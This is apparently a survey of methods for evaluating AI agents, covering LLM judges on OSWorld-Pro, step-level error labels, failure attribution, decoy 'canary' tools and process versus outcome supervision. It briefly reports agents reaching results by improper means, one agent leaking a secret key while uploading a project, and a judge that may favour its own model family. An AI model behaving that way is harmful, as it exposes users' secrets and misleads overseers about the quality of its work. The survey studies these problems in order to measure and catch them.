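|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasibility | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completion | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The agreement between people on OSWorld-Pro is unusually high. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators judge web agents' trials as a whole. Their kappas were 0.53–0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and only 0.36–0.45 on how well it had worked. People probably agree more easily on narrow questions about single steps, with written rules for each answer. The OSWorld-Pro figures may also be somewhat inflated if they use labels that annotators revised after the reviewer's comments. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they do.

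None of the four labels records whether the agent's method was acceptable. Wang and colleagues argue that process-based evaluation can expose agents that reach the right result by improper means. A trace contains the evidence, but a grader has to look for it. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes separate checks for harmful side effects, which found an agent that uploaded a project as requested and leaked a secret key along with it.

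### Where the judge is reliable

The judge is good at deciding what the agent completed. It gave the right final status for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer. The 94.1% figure is a better measure of this ability than the 94.3 in the table, which covers only steps where the judge answered the three earlier questions correctly.

The judge is much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. People marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, and the judge did so in only 5.1%. Its macro-F1 of 61.9 is a modest improvement on the score of about 46 it would get by always answering "feasible". Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is partly subjective, since a menu option can seem missing until somebody opens the right submenu. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-Sol answered "infeasible" more often, in 9.7% of cases.

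A developer can therefore rely on the judge to find the subgoal where an agent stopped, but should read the trace before accepting the judge's explanation.

Long traces are awkward to judge because they can contain hundreds of screenshots. Wang and colleagues first asked the judge about each pair of step and subgoal separately, then about each step with a memory of earlier answers, and finally about the whole trace in a single request. Only GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size. Evidence from phone agents also favours judging the whole trace. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that assessed steps separately agreed less with people than one that assessed whole traces, mainly because it was more lenient.

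Rosset and colleagues' system avoids such large requests by scoring every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and passing on only the most relevant ones. On two sets of human-labelled trials, it wrongly accepted 1% and 8% of failures, while the older WebVoyager judge, in its original configuration, accepted 45% and 60%.

It is unclear how well the OSWorld-Pro judge works on the longest traces. The human-labelled traces averaged 55 steps and had at most 149, but MiniMax M3, one of the models in the benchmark, averaged 201 steps per task. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found no loss of accuracy on longer traces in its own tests, but warned that strong agents and long traces together might produce new kinds of error.

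The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, also graded itself and other models from its own family. Wang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that it ranked four other models above itself on completed tasks. But the three GPT-5.6 models take the top three places for completed subgoals. They may deserve those places, and human labels for a sample of each model's traces would show whether the judge favored its own family.

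Any judge working from screenshots can miss mistakes. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, and the result would look almost right on the screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. Code that inspected the final state of the applications agreed with people on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge that read the trace and selected screenshots agreed on 95. The comparison favours code somewhat, because the researchers had excluded tasks that code could not fully check. Still, for the business review it would make sense to inspect the finished files with code and use the judge to study the steps.

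### From a failure to a component

Wang and colleagues ran each model once on all 305 tasks. For each type of action, they calculated how often a step made progress when the subgoal was feasible. They also counted the steps each model took on subgoals it completed, on feasible subgoals it failed, and on impossible ones.

| Model | Tasks completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Clicks that made progress | Drags and moves that made progress | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed feasible subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
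|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 84.7% | 57.3% | 5.6 | 10.7 | 26.8 |
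| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

The first six models' task completion scores are too close to rank from one trial per task, since each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The other columns separate these models much better, but the progress figures depend on one of the judge's weaker labels, so only large differences in progress deserve attention.

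Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 78% of its keyboard actions. In one trace, it repeatedly missed the button to close a window. A developer should first check the harness, because an error in converting screen coordinates would have the same effect. If the coordinates are right, the weakness is in the model, and its trainers could give it more practice at pointing.

A developer who can't retrain the model could steer it towards keyboard shortcuts or give it a text list of on-screen items and their positions. In the original OSWorld experiments, adding such a list to the screenshots raised GPT-4V's success rate from 5.26% to 12.17% but lowered Gemini Pro Vision's from 5.80% to 3.48%, so the list needs testing with the developer's own model.

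Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the share of drags and pointer movements that made progress rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically to use the pointer. A developer whose agent has to rearrange objects on the screen would therefore switch models or look for menu commands that replace dragging. The share of completed tasks rose by only one point, so a developer who saw only that score would have missed the improvement. The small rise also suggests that dragging was not what held the older model back on most tasks.

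Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. The control loop is the obvious component to change. It could make the agent compare its work with the remaining subgoals after a set number of steps, and stop when none remain.

Such a limit could do harm if it discouraged the agent from checking its work. OSWorld-Pro's rules generally count verification as no progress, but *OSWORLD 2.0* found that agents often fail because they skip it. It also found that agents spend less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Steps are also an imperfect measure of efficiency, because some models pack several actions into one step. Kimi K3 took only 42 steps per task but generated about 126,000 tokens, more than any other model in the comparison.

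Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, and MiniMax M3 took 80.7. To reduce this, a developer could tell the agent in the prompt when to report an obstacle, and limit the steps per subgoal in the control loop. OSWorld already has an action for declaring a task impossible.

A low step count on this measure may only mean that the model gives up easily. Claude Opus 5 looks much better, abandoning impossible subgoals after 9.5 steps, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it recognises them quickly. But it also gave up on feasible subgoals after only 10.5 steps. Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, abandoned impossible subgoals after 12.5 steps and completed only 29% of the feasible ones. A developer who adds a step limit should therefore also test it on difficult but feasible subgoals, as Anthropic tested web search on questions that did and did not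 need it.

### Completing most subgoals but fewer tasks

GPT-5.6-Luna completed 93.2% of feasible subgoals but only 74.4% of tasks, because a task counts only if the agent completes all its feasible subgoals. If every task had 9.2 subgoals and the agent's chances on each were independent, it would complete even fewer:

0.932^9.2 ≈ 52%

The actual figure is higher because failures cluster in the same tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, and an agent that fails an early subgoal often can't reach the later ones. Luna's missed subgoals are therefore all in about a quarter of the tasks.

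The two percentages together also show how far an agent falls short on the tasks it fails. Luna missed roughly 190 subgoals in 78 unfinished tasks, or about 2.4 per task. Claude Opus 5 left 74 tasks unfinished but missed about 400 subgoals, or 5.5 per task. Luna's developers might look for small omissions near the end of a task, while Opus 5's developers might look for obstacles that stop it early.

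When an agent misses several subgoals, the first is usually the one to investigate, because the later misses may not be separate faults. Rosset and colleagues warn that when criteria depend on one another, an agent that makes a single early mistake loses points on all the later ones, and they design their scoring to prevent this. In OSWorld-Pro, the subgoals deliberately depend on one another because they measure how far the agent got.

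Partial scores can also hide an improvement. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when the harness allowed one tool call per step and 18.2% when it allowed several, while its average partial score stayed at 49%. The gain amounts to about five of the 108 tasks, so it needs repeated trials to confirm, but it is worth following up because users care about finished work.

### Comparing OSWorld-Pro with OSWorld

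Wang and colleagues emphasise that Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, against 83.4% on OSWorld. MiniMax M3 scored 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, against 75.2% on OSWorld. These figures can't show whether process-based evaluation exposes weaknesses that a check of the final state overlooks.

Tasks in OSWorld-Pro involve 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and many run on unfamiliar systems. MiniMax M3 completed 40.2% of the tasks with rarely tested applications but only 10.1% of those on other Linux versions and desktops. OSWorld-Pro also allows an agent up to 250 turns, compared with 100 in OSWorld.

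Harder tasks alone can lower scores much more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on *OSWORLD 2.0*, although both benchmarks grade the final state. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model trained to use computers, drops from 52.3% on OSWorld to 5.7% on OpenComputer, where code also checks the final state.

The gap for Opus 5 is also uncertain. With one trial per task, the 7.7-point difference has a standard error of about three points. The abstract attributes the 83.4% to Opus 5, but the results section attributes it only to "the top Opus model".

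The headline score is also close to an outcome score, because an agent gets credit for a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal, regardless of how efficiently it works. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page defines binary accuracy almost the same way, as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The main difference is that OSWorld-Pro's judge identifies the completed subgoals from the trace.

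OSWorld-Pro also leaves out subgoals that human annotators considered impossible. But they could judge feasibility only for subgoals that the recorded agent attempted, and it did not attempt 23.1% of the subgoals. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the score treats the unattempted ones.

Rosset and colleagues scored the same web agent trials by process and by outcome, which makes it possible to measure what process-based evaluation adds. On one benchmark, GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of trials by the process score and in 39.9% by the outcome score. They attribute such differences mainly to obstacles the agent could not control, such as a sold-out product or a login page for which it had no password. A developer who saw only the outcome score might try to fix an agent that had worked correctly.

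### The cost of the labels

Annotators spent five to 20 hours on each OSWorld-Pro task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 hours, or about 16 hours per task. OSWorld took about five hours per task, and its total of 1,800 hours included writing the tasks and the code that grades them.

Most teams would not need to repeat this work. Wang and colleagues' best judge cost about $250 for all 305 traces, or 82 cents each. The cheapest GPT-5.6 model, at its highest reasoning setting, cost about five cents per trace and gave the right final status for 91.2% of subgoals. A team could write subgoals for its own tasks and have people label a small sample of traces to check the judge. The sample should include long traces and impossible subgoals, since the judge's accuracy is most doubtful there.

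Wang and colleagues suggest using the results to improve harnesses or to reward agents during training, but leave both to future work. They did not change any agent based on their findings, so their diagnoses remain untested. A simple test would be to rerun MiniMax M3 with a list of screen items and their positions. If poor clicking was the main obstacle, the agent should complete more tasks as well as click more accurately.

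## Locating the wrong step and the wrong tool choice

Subgoal scores show how far an agent got, but not whether each action was right. If a support agent cancels the wrong order, the developer needs to find the message in which the agent first confused two orders. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people judge every step (one agent message and any tool calls in it) of 1,000 traces, then tested how well language models could judge the same steps.

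### Three labels for a step

Each step gets one of three step labels:

- **+1** means that the step is correct and advances the task, for instance by calling the right tool or by correcting an earlier mistake.
- **0** means that the step is reasonable but has little or no effect, such as opening a valid web page that turns out to be offline.
- **−1** means that the step is wrong or harmful. The agent may have misread a tool result, broken a policy, invented evidence or repeated a failed action without changing anything.

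The neutral label covers exploration. An agent often doesn't know where a piece of information is, so it has to try several places. With only two labels, an annotator would have to count a sensible search that found nothing as either progress or a mistake. Using those labels to improve the agent would then encourage aimless searching or discourage necessary searching. For the same reason, the instructions for LLM judges allow them to use only the information the agent had at that point.

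Fan and colleagues also let errors spread. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it gets −1 too, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Here is how the rules apply to an invented trace in which a customer wants to cancel a lamp:

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls verify_identity with the customer's details, successfully | +1 | The policy requires it |
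| 2 | Searches for the lamp order, but the service times out | 0 | The attempt was sensible and the failure external |
| 3 | Lists all open orders and finds a lamp (118) and a kettle (181) | +1 | The agent now has what it needs |
| 4 | Tells the customer that the lamp is order 181 and asks for confirmation | −1 | It misread the list |
| 5 | Calls cancel_order for 181 after the customer agrees | −1 | The call depends on step 4 |
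| 6 | Reports that the lamp is cancelled | −1 | The report depends on step 4 |
| 7 | Admits the mistake when the customer objects, reopens 181 and offers to cancel 118 | +1 | It corrects the error |
| 8 | Calls cancel_order for 118 after the customer agrees | +1 | The task is complete |

Step 5 looks fine on its own, because the customer had confirmed and the agent cancelled the order it had named. Under the rule, the developer goes back to step 4. An outcome check would pass this trial, since the lamp is cancelled and the kettle is not. A check that verification came before cancellation would also pass it. But if the warehouse had been unable to reopen the kettle order, the same misreading would have left the customer without her kettle.

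Under this rule, the number of −1 labels depends on both how many mistakes there were and how long they went uncorrected. In the customer-service traces, 48.0% of steps in failed trials were wrong, compared with 8.0% in successful ones. Fan and colleagues infer that trials fail because mistakes accumulate, not because of a single mistake. The percentages can't establish this, because one early mistake can make a dozen later steps count as wrong.

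### How far people and models agree

The traces come from 200 tasks, 50 from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that combine several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (research with web pages and files), BFCL (sequences of tool calls) and τ²-bench (customer service). Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted each task, taking 8,509 steps in total. Two annotators labelled each trace independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (Cohen's kappa 0.767).

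The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have led them to the same answers. To check this, Fan and colleagues had other people relabel 100 traces without suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. The five-point gap means the suggestions may have had some influence, but the annotators did not just copy the models, whose labels matched the final ones only 67–72% of the time.

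Twenty models then served as judges. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which a judge gave the human label. First-error accuracy considers only the first −1 in each trace:

first-error accuracy = traces where judge and people chose the same first error, or both found none / all traces

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
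| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Most steps are correct, so a judge can score well by approving nearly everything. Based on the published share of each label, a judge that always answered +1 would reach a step accuracy of about 63%, higher than that of Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B both gave +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they frequently labeled correct. A judge's approval therefore doesn't establish that a trace is free of mistakes.

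Judges also did worse on long traces, where developers need them most. On the longest quarter of traces from each benchmark, step accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by about 11 to 22.

### Agents that stop early

Of the five models that produced the traces, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. On difficult tasks it tended to give up early, before making many mistakes.

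Suppose one support agent verifies the customer and then wrongly says that it can't cancel orders. One of its two steps is correct (50%). Another agent verifies the customer, finds the order, checks the policy and then makes a mistake that spoils its next six steps. The second agent got further, even though only three of its ten steps are correct (30%).

Fan and colleagues offer first-error accuracy as a way to make comparisons fair. It helps when comparing judges, because every trace counts once, whatever its length, and a judge gets no extra credit for rejecting the many steps after an obvious failure. But the metric measures how well a judge agrees with people, so it can't correct an agent's inflated share of correct steps. To compare two agents, a developer can report that share together with task success, or compare how much each agent achieved on the same task before its first error.

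### Choosing the best of several attempts

Step labels can also help pick one attempt out of several. Fan and colleagues asked a judge to choose one of eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA tasks. The simplest method took the first attempt the judge considered successful. A two-stage method used step labels to choose among all the attempts the judge considered successful.

| Judge | Final verdict only | Share of +1 steps only | Verdict, then steps |
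|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels helped all five judges, but the experiment was small. The percentages correspond to 53 tasks, so DeepSeek's gain with reasoning was four tasks and Gemini's was one. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved.

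Carrying errors forward to later steps seems to matter for this use. When DeepSeek with reasoning judged each step independently instead, its result fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, and Gemini's fell from 58.5% to 52.8%. DeepSeek without reasoning improved slightly, from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps only if the judge can reliably trace how one error leads to others. If it can't, one false −1 can cause many good steps to be marked wrong. Developers can also turn such step labels into rewards for training.

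### Attributing a failure to one step

After a failed trial, a developer usually wants to know which step to fix. Research on failure attribution tries to find the decisive error, which *FALAT* (2026) defines as one whose correction would have made the trial succeed. *DCFA* (2026) distinguishes finding this error from listing every error in a trace and from finding the error that starts a cascade.

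The decisive error may come after the first −1. If the agent had corrected the mix-up over the kettle and later sent the customer's other parcel to the wrong address, step 4 would still be the first error, but fixing it would not have made the trial succeed. The decisive error can also come before the failure becomes visible. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the final count appears at step 19. The method identifies step 16 as the decisive error, in agreement with the human annotation.

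*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When, a benchmark of failed trials by teams of agents. Each model had to name the decisive step, and it also got credit for identifying the right agent if that agent had taken the step the model named. The short traces average nine steps and the long ones 29.

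| Model | Short traces: agent | Short traces: step | Long traces: agent | Long traces: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

A random guess would find the step about 11% of the time on a short trace of average length and 3% on a long one. The models do far better than chance, but on long traces they pick an incorrect step more often than the correct one. The differences between models amount to only a few traces, since the scores cover just 63 short and 28 long ones, and Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on the long ones by a single trace. These scores are not directly comparable with first-error accuracy, which also gives a judge credit for recognising a trace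 without errors, because every trial in Who&When failed.

A faulty step may be easier to identify from a model's internal activations than from its output. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier to pick out the faulty step from a small model's activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B on short traces, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time, while the best of three prompting methods reached 14.3%. They conclude that models encode the faulty step but often fail to name it. However, the classifier learned from labelled traces and the prompted model did not, which could explain some of the gap.

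Breaking the diagnosis into stages can also help. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a plain LLM judge found the faulty step in 2–4% of traces from the AgentErrata dataset. A method that first summarised the agent's behaviour and then compared possible causes found it in 28–31%. The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so the gain may be smaller with current models.

Locating the cause of a failure is hard partly because there may be more than one. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, note that most methods assume a single cause, although several small mistakes can combine to produce a failure. Researchers also disagree about whether to attribute a failure to a step, an agent, a type of error or a flaw in the workflow. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), human labels for the steps in failed traces are costly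 and often ambiguous.

A developer can test whether a suspected step caused the failure. The survey describes a method called DoVer, which changes the step, replays the trial from there and compares the results. Because an agent can act differently on each run, the developer should also replay the trial several times without the change.

### Five faults in using tools

Many wrong steps are faulty tool calls, which code can often detect by comparison with a reference. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, collected 1,228 working tools from ten fields, such as travel and finance, and wrote several thousand requests with reference traces. Some requests need independent calls, such as a flight search and a hotel search. Others need a chain in which each call uses the result of the last. The most common faults relate to the benchmark's measures as follows:

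| Fault | Example in the shop | Measure in TRAJECT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent changes the delivery address instead of cancelling | Exact match with the reference tools |
| Missing call | It never looks up the order | Inclusion, the share of reference tools that it called |
| Wrong arguments | It passes the kettle's order number | Usage, the match between its arguments and the reference |
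| Wrong order | It cancels before it looks up the order | Exact match, for chains of dependent calls |
| Misread result | It takes the kettle for the lamp | No separate measure, only the final answer |

Comparing tool calls does not locate the error in the last row. In the invented trace, the agent called suitable tools in a suitable order but misread the list. When all the calls match but the final answer is wrong, a developer could suspect a misreading, and would then have to read the trace or ask a judge to label the steps.

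For each set of independent calls, He and colleagues wrote a simple request that states what is needed and a hard one that only implies it. Claude 4 chose exactly the right tools for 84.6% of simple requests and 44.5% of hard ones. Its inclusion score on the hard requests was 66.8%, so it often chose some of the right tools but not all of them. For most models, performance fell fastest as the number of tools rose from three to five. In the failed traces, models made unnecessary calls, ignored a tool's parameters when choosing it, and confused similar tools, such as the search functions of two music services.

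The measures can also reveal a fault outside the model. An agent with many tools may use a retriever, a search program that selects a few tools to show the model. When the retriever searched only once, using a hard request as its query, Claude 4's exact-match rate fell to about 3% because the retriever found fewer than 60% of the required tools. The rate was 47.2% when the retriever searched again before each step. A developer who saw only the final answers might have replaced the model instead of changing the retrieval method.

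These models are all from 2025. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that the benchmark mainly tests one-shot prediction, with every tool described in the prompt. In that study, agents could search for tools and retry wrong calls, which is closer to how current agents work.

### Decoys that reveal why a tool was chosen

An exact-match score can show that an agent chose the wrong tool, but not why. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) therefore adds decoys, called canaries, to an agent's tools. Each canary copies a real tool but changes one property, so that choosing it suggests a particular weakness. The paper uses six canaries for each of 12 real tools and tests eight models on 120 tasks. Each model ran each task three times under each of three conditions: without canaries, with the canaries most relevant to the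 task, and with all six types. This gave 8,640 runs.

The table shows how often models chose each type of decoy when only the relevant decoys were present. The hosted models are two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Decoy | What is wrong with it | Example of a choice | Six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | It advertises power the task doesn't need | advanced_convert_units, to convert five miles | 21.6% | 19.7% |
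| Prerequisite blindness | It needs a login that its description omits | private_read_file, to read a local note | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | It covers only one special case | get_forecast_mumbai, for a forecast for Mumbai | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Its description admits that its data is old | find_online, for the latest exchange rate | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Temporal decoy | It carries an outdated version or date | news_search_2023, for the latest news | 0.9% | 25.5% |
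| Parameter trap | It requires an argument the agent lacks | get_weather_v2, which needs an access key | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The average share of tool calls that went to decoys ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. More expensive or newer models did not always choose better. GPT-4.1 sent 31.1% of its calls to decoys and GPT-5.2 sent 17.8%, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash sent 4.1%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.9%.

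Capability mirages were the main weakness of the hosted models, so a developer might first remove boastful words from tool descriptions. When Anand and Chattaraj toned down the wording, GPT-4.1's rate of choosing these decoys fell only from 57.9% to 49.2%. Presenting all six types of decoy at once lowered the rate further, to 28.6%, possibly because the model compared the descriptions more carefully.

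Some of these choices are less clearly wrong than the name "trap" suggests. An agent can't know about a login requirement that the description omits, and under Fan and colleagues' rules a first attempt would probably count as neutral exploration. A tool built for Mumbai may be a sensible choice for forecasting Mumbai's weather. Whether the agent recovers is more informative than its first choice. Among runs in which an agent chose a decoy, 52% of those where it later switched to a correct tool succeeded, compared with 16% of those where it did not. These runs were not randomly assigned, and stronger models recover and succeed more often, so recovery may not account for the whole difference.

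One author wrote the tasks as templates, and the tools returned invented data. A team would learn more from decoys of its own tools. For example, the shop could add an advanced_cancel_order and see whether the agent chooses it over the original.

### When the order of steps is a requirement

Anthropic warns developers against requiring a specific sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. It advises them to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

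TRAJECT-Bench supports this warning. One of its hard requests is for guest feedback from "a major U.S. hotel aggregator". The reference trace uses Priceline, so an agent that consulted another large booking site would not match it. The reference call also includes a hotel ID that is not in the request. Across the hard requests, GPT-5 mini matched the reference tools exactly on 15.5% but gave an accepted answer on 38.0%, so it reached an accepted answer with a different set of tools on at least 22.5%. Not every such approach was sound, because models sometimes answer from memory and an LLM judge decided which answers to accept. But a developer who treated every mismatch as a fault would have tried to fix many trials that had worked.

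Sometimes the order of steps is itself a requirement. Suppose the support agent pays a refund before verifying the customer. If the customer is genuine, the final state is the same as in a correct trial. If the customer is an impostor, the money has gone by the time verification fails. A process check catches this fault with any customer, while an outcome check can catch it only if the suite includes a task with an impostor, where the correct final state has no refund.

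The same agent might read the refund policy before or after verifying the customer, and either order is fine. A test that requires verification, policy, refund and confirmation in that order would wrongly fail a run that reads the policy first. A better test would require only that any refund follow a successful verification of the same customer.

Both sides can accept such a test, and Anthropic's own examples partly apply it. Its sample refund task requires a call to verify_identity, but a grader that checked only whether the agent made the call would pass an agent that verified the customer too late. Anthropic also recommends partial credit for an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which means giving credit for steps. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the path to specify. A developer can decide by asking whether the shop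 would object to a different order of steps even if the final state were correct.

### Grading a path without a reference

Two recent methods examine the path without comparing it to a model answer. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, propose TRACE, which uses an LLM judge and a list of everything the agent has learned from its tools. This evidence bank records each tool call with its input and result. The judge uses it to answer three questions:

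1. Which pieces of evidence were necessary for the final answer?
2. Does each of the agent's stated thoughts follow from the evidence collected so far?
3. If a tool failed, did the agent recognise this and try a sensible alternative?

The first answer gives an efficiency score:

efficiency = necessary pieces of evidence / all pieces of evidence

An agent that made five calls but needed only four would score 0.8, whichever tools it chose. The method counts only unnecessary calls among those the agent made, so it would not detect whether a different approach could have used fewer.

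To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and tool failures into correct traces and measured how often a judge labelled the steps correctly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, accuracy on unnecessary steps rose from 81.5% with the plain trace to 94.2% with the evidence bank. Accuracy on unsupported thoughts rose by only one point, to 95.4%, and fell by about one point on responses to tool failures. On a second dataset, the evidence bank made little difference for the stronger judges. Inserted flaws may also be easier to notice than those agents produce themselves.

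The efficiency score can penalise steps that a policy requires. An agent can deduce that order 118 is cancelled without the result of verify_identity, so a judge could classify the identity check as waste. A developer who optimised the agent for this score might then remove a step that protects customers.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with code. A person approves a contract that sets out what the agent must check, which records it may use and which time limits apply. The code then compares the trace with the contract and accepts any path that complies. For the shop, a contract might require the agent to search the order database before claiming that an order doesn't exist, and forbid it to open another customer's account. The agent could still choose which record to read first.

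In Flynt's main example, an agent had to find out whether somebody at a simulated company had created a certain page on a certain date. The agent answered that the page did not exist, but it had never opened the document that proved otherwise. Two LLM judges, which received only the question and the agent's written response, scored the response 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval gave 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the path. For questions about whether something is missing, the path has more weight:

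0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 ≈ 0.191

The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage, because they had neither the trace nor the correct answer. The agent's answer was also wrong, so comparing it with the correct answer would have caught the error. The method adds the most when an answer happens to be right but the agent had no proper basis for it, for example if it correctly says that no refund exists but never checked.

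Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about the simulated company. The main practical risk is an incomplete contract. The software drafts the contract from an observed run of the agent, so if the agent didn't check the customer's identity in that run, the draft won't require that check. Flynt advises drafting from a varied set of runs, but a person still has to notice any requirement that the agent ignored in all of them.

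## Training on final results and on single steps

Developers can use evaluation results to train an agent's model, as well as to improve the agent without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the final result. Under process supervision, the model also gets feedback on single steps.

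### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to compare training on final results with training on single steps. They started from a 70-billion-parameter language model. In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated this for five rounds. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

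The researchers also trained two reward models, which predict how good an answer or a step is. The outcome reward model learned to estimate, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. At test time the arithmetic model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

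| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The final answers were similar because faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number in arithmetic, so checking the answer removes most bad solutions. But the check keeps every solution that reaches the right number by luck. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, which is correct. Outcome-based training reinforces this solution, but a person writing an example for others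 to imitate would not write it.

The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. In the first row of the table, the rate is 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. The comparison also does not separate the kind of feedback from its amount, since a human solution contains hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) and a final answer contains one to four.

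Although the outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, it agreed with human step labels more often (85% of steps) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Training the five-example model to favour solutions that this reward model scored highly, instead of all solutions with the right answer, reduced faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. For models that had first imitated human solutions, training with either reward model gave almost the same results. So in arithmetic, human step labels added little once there was a good outcome reward model.

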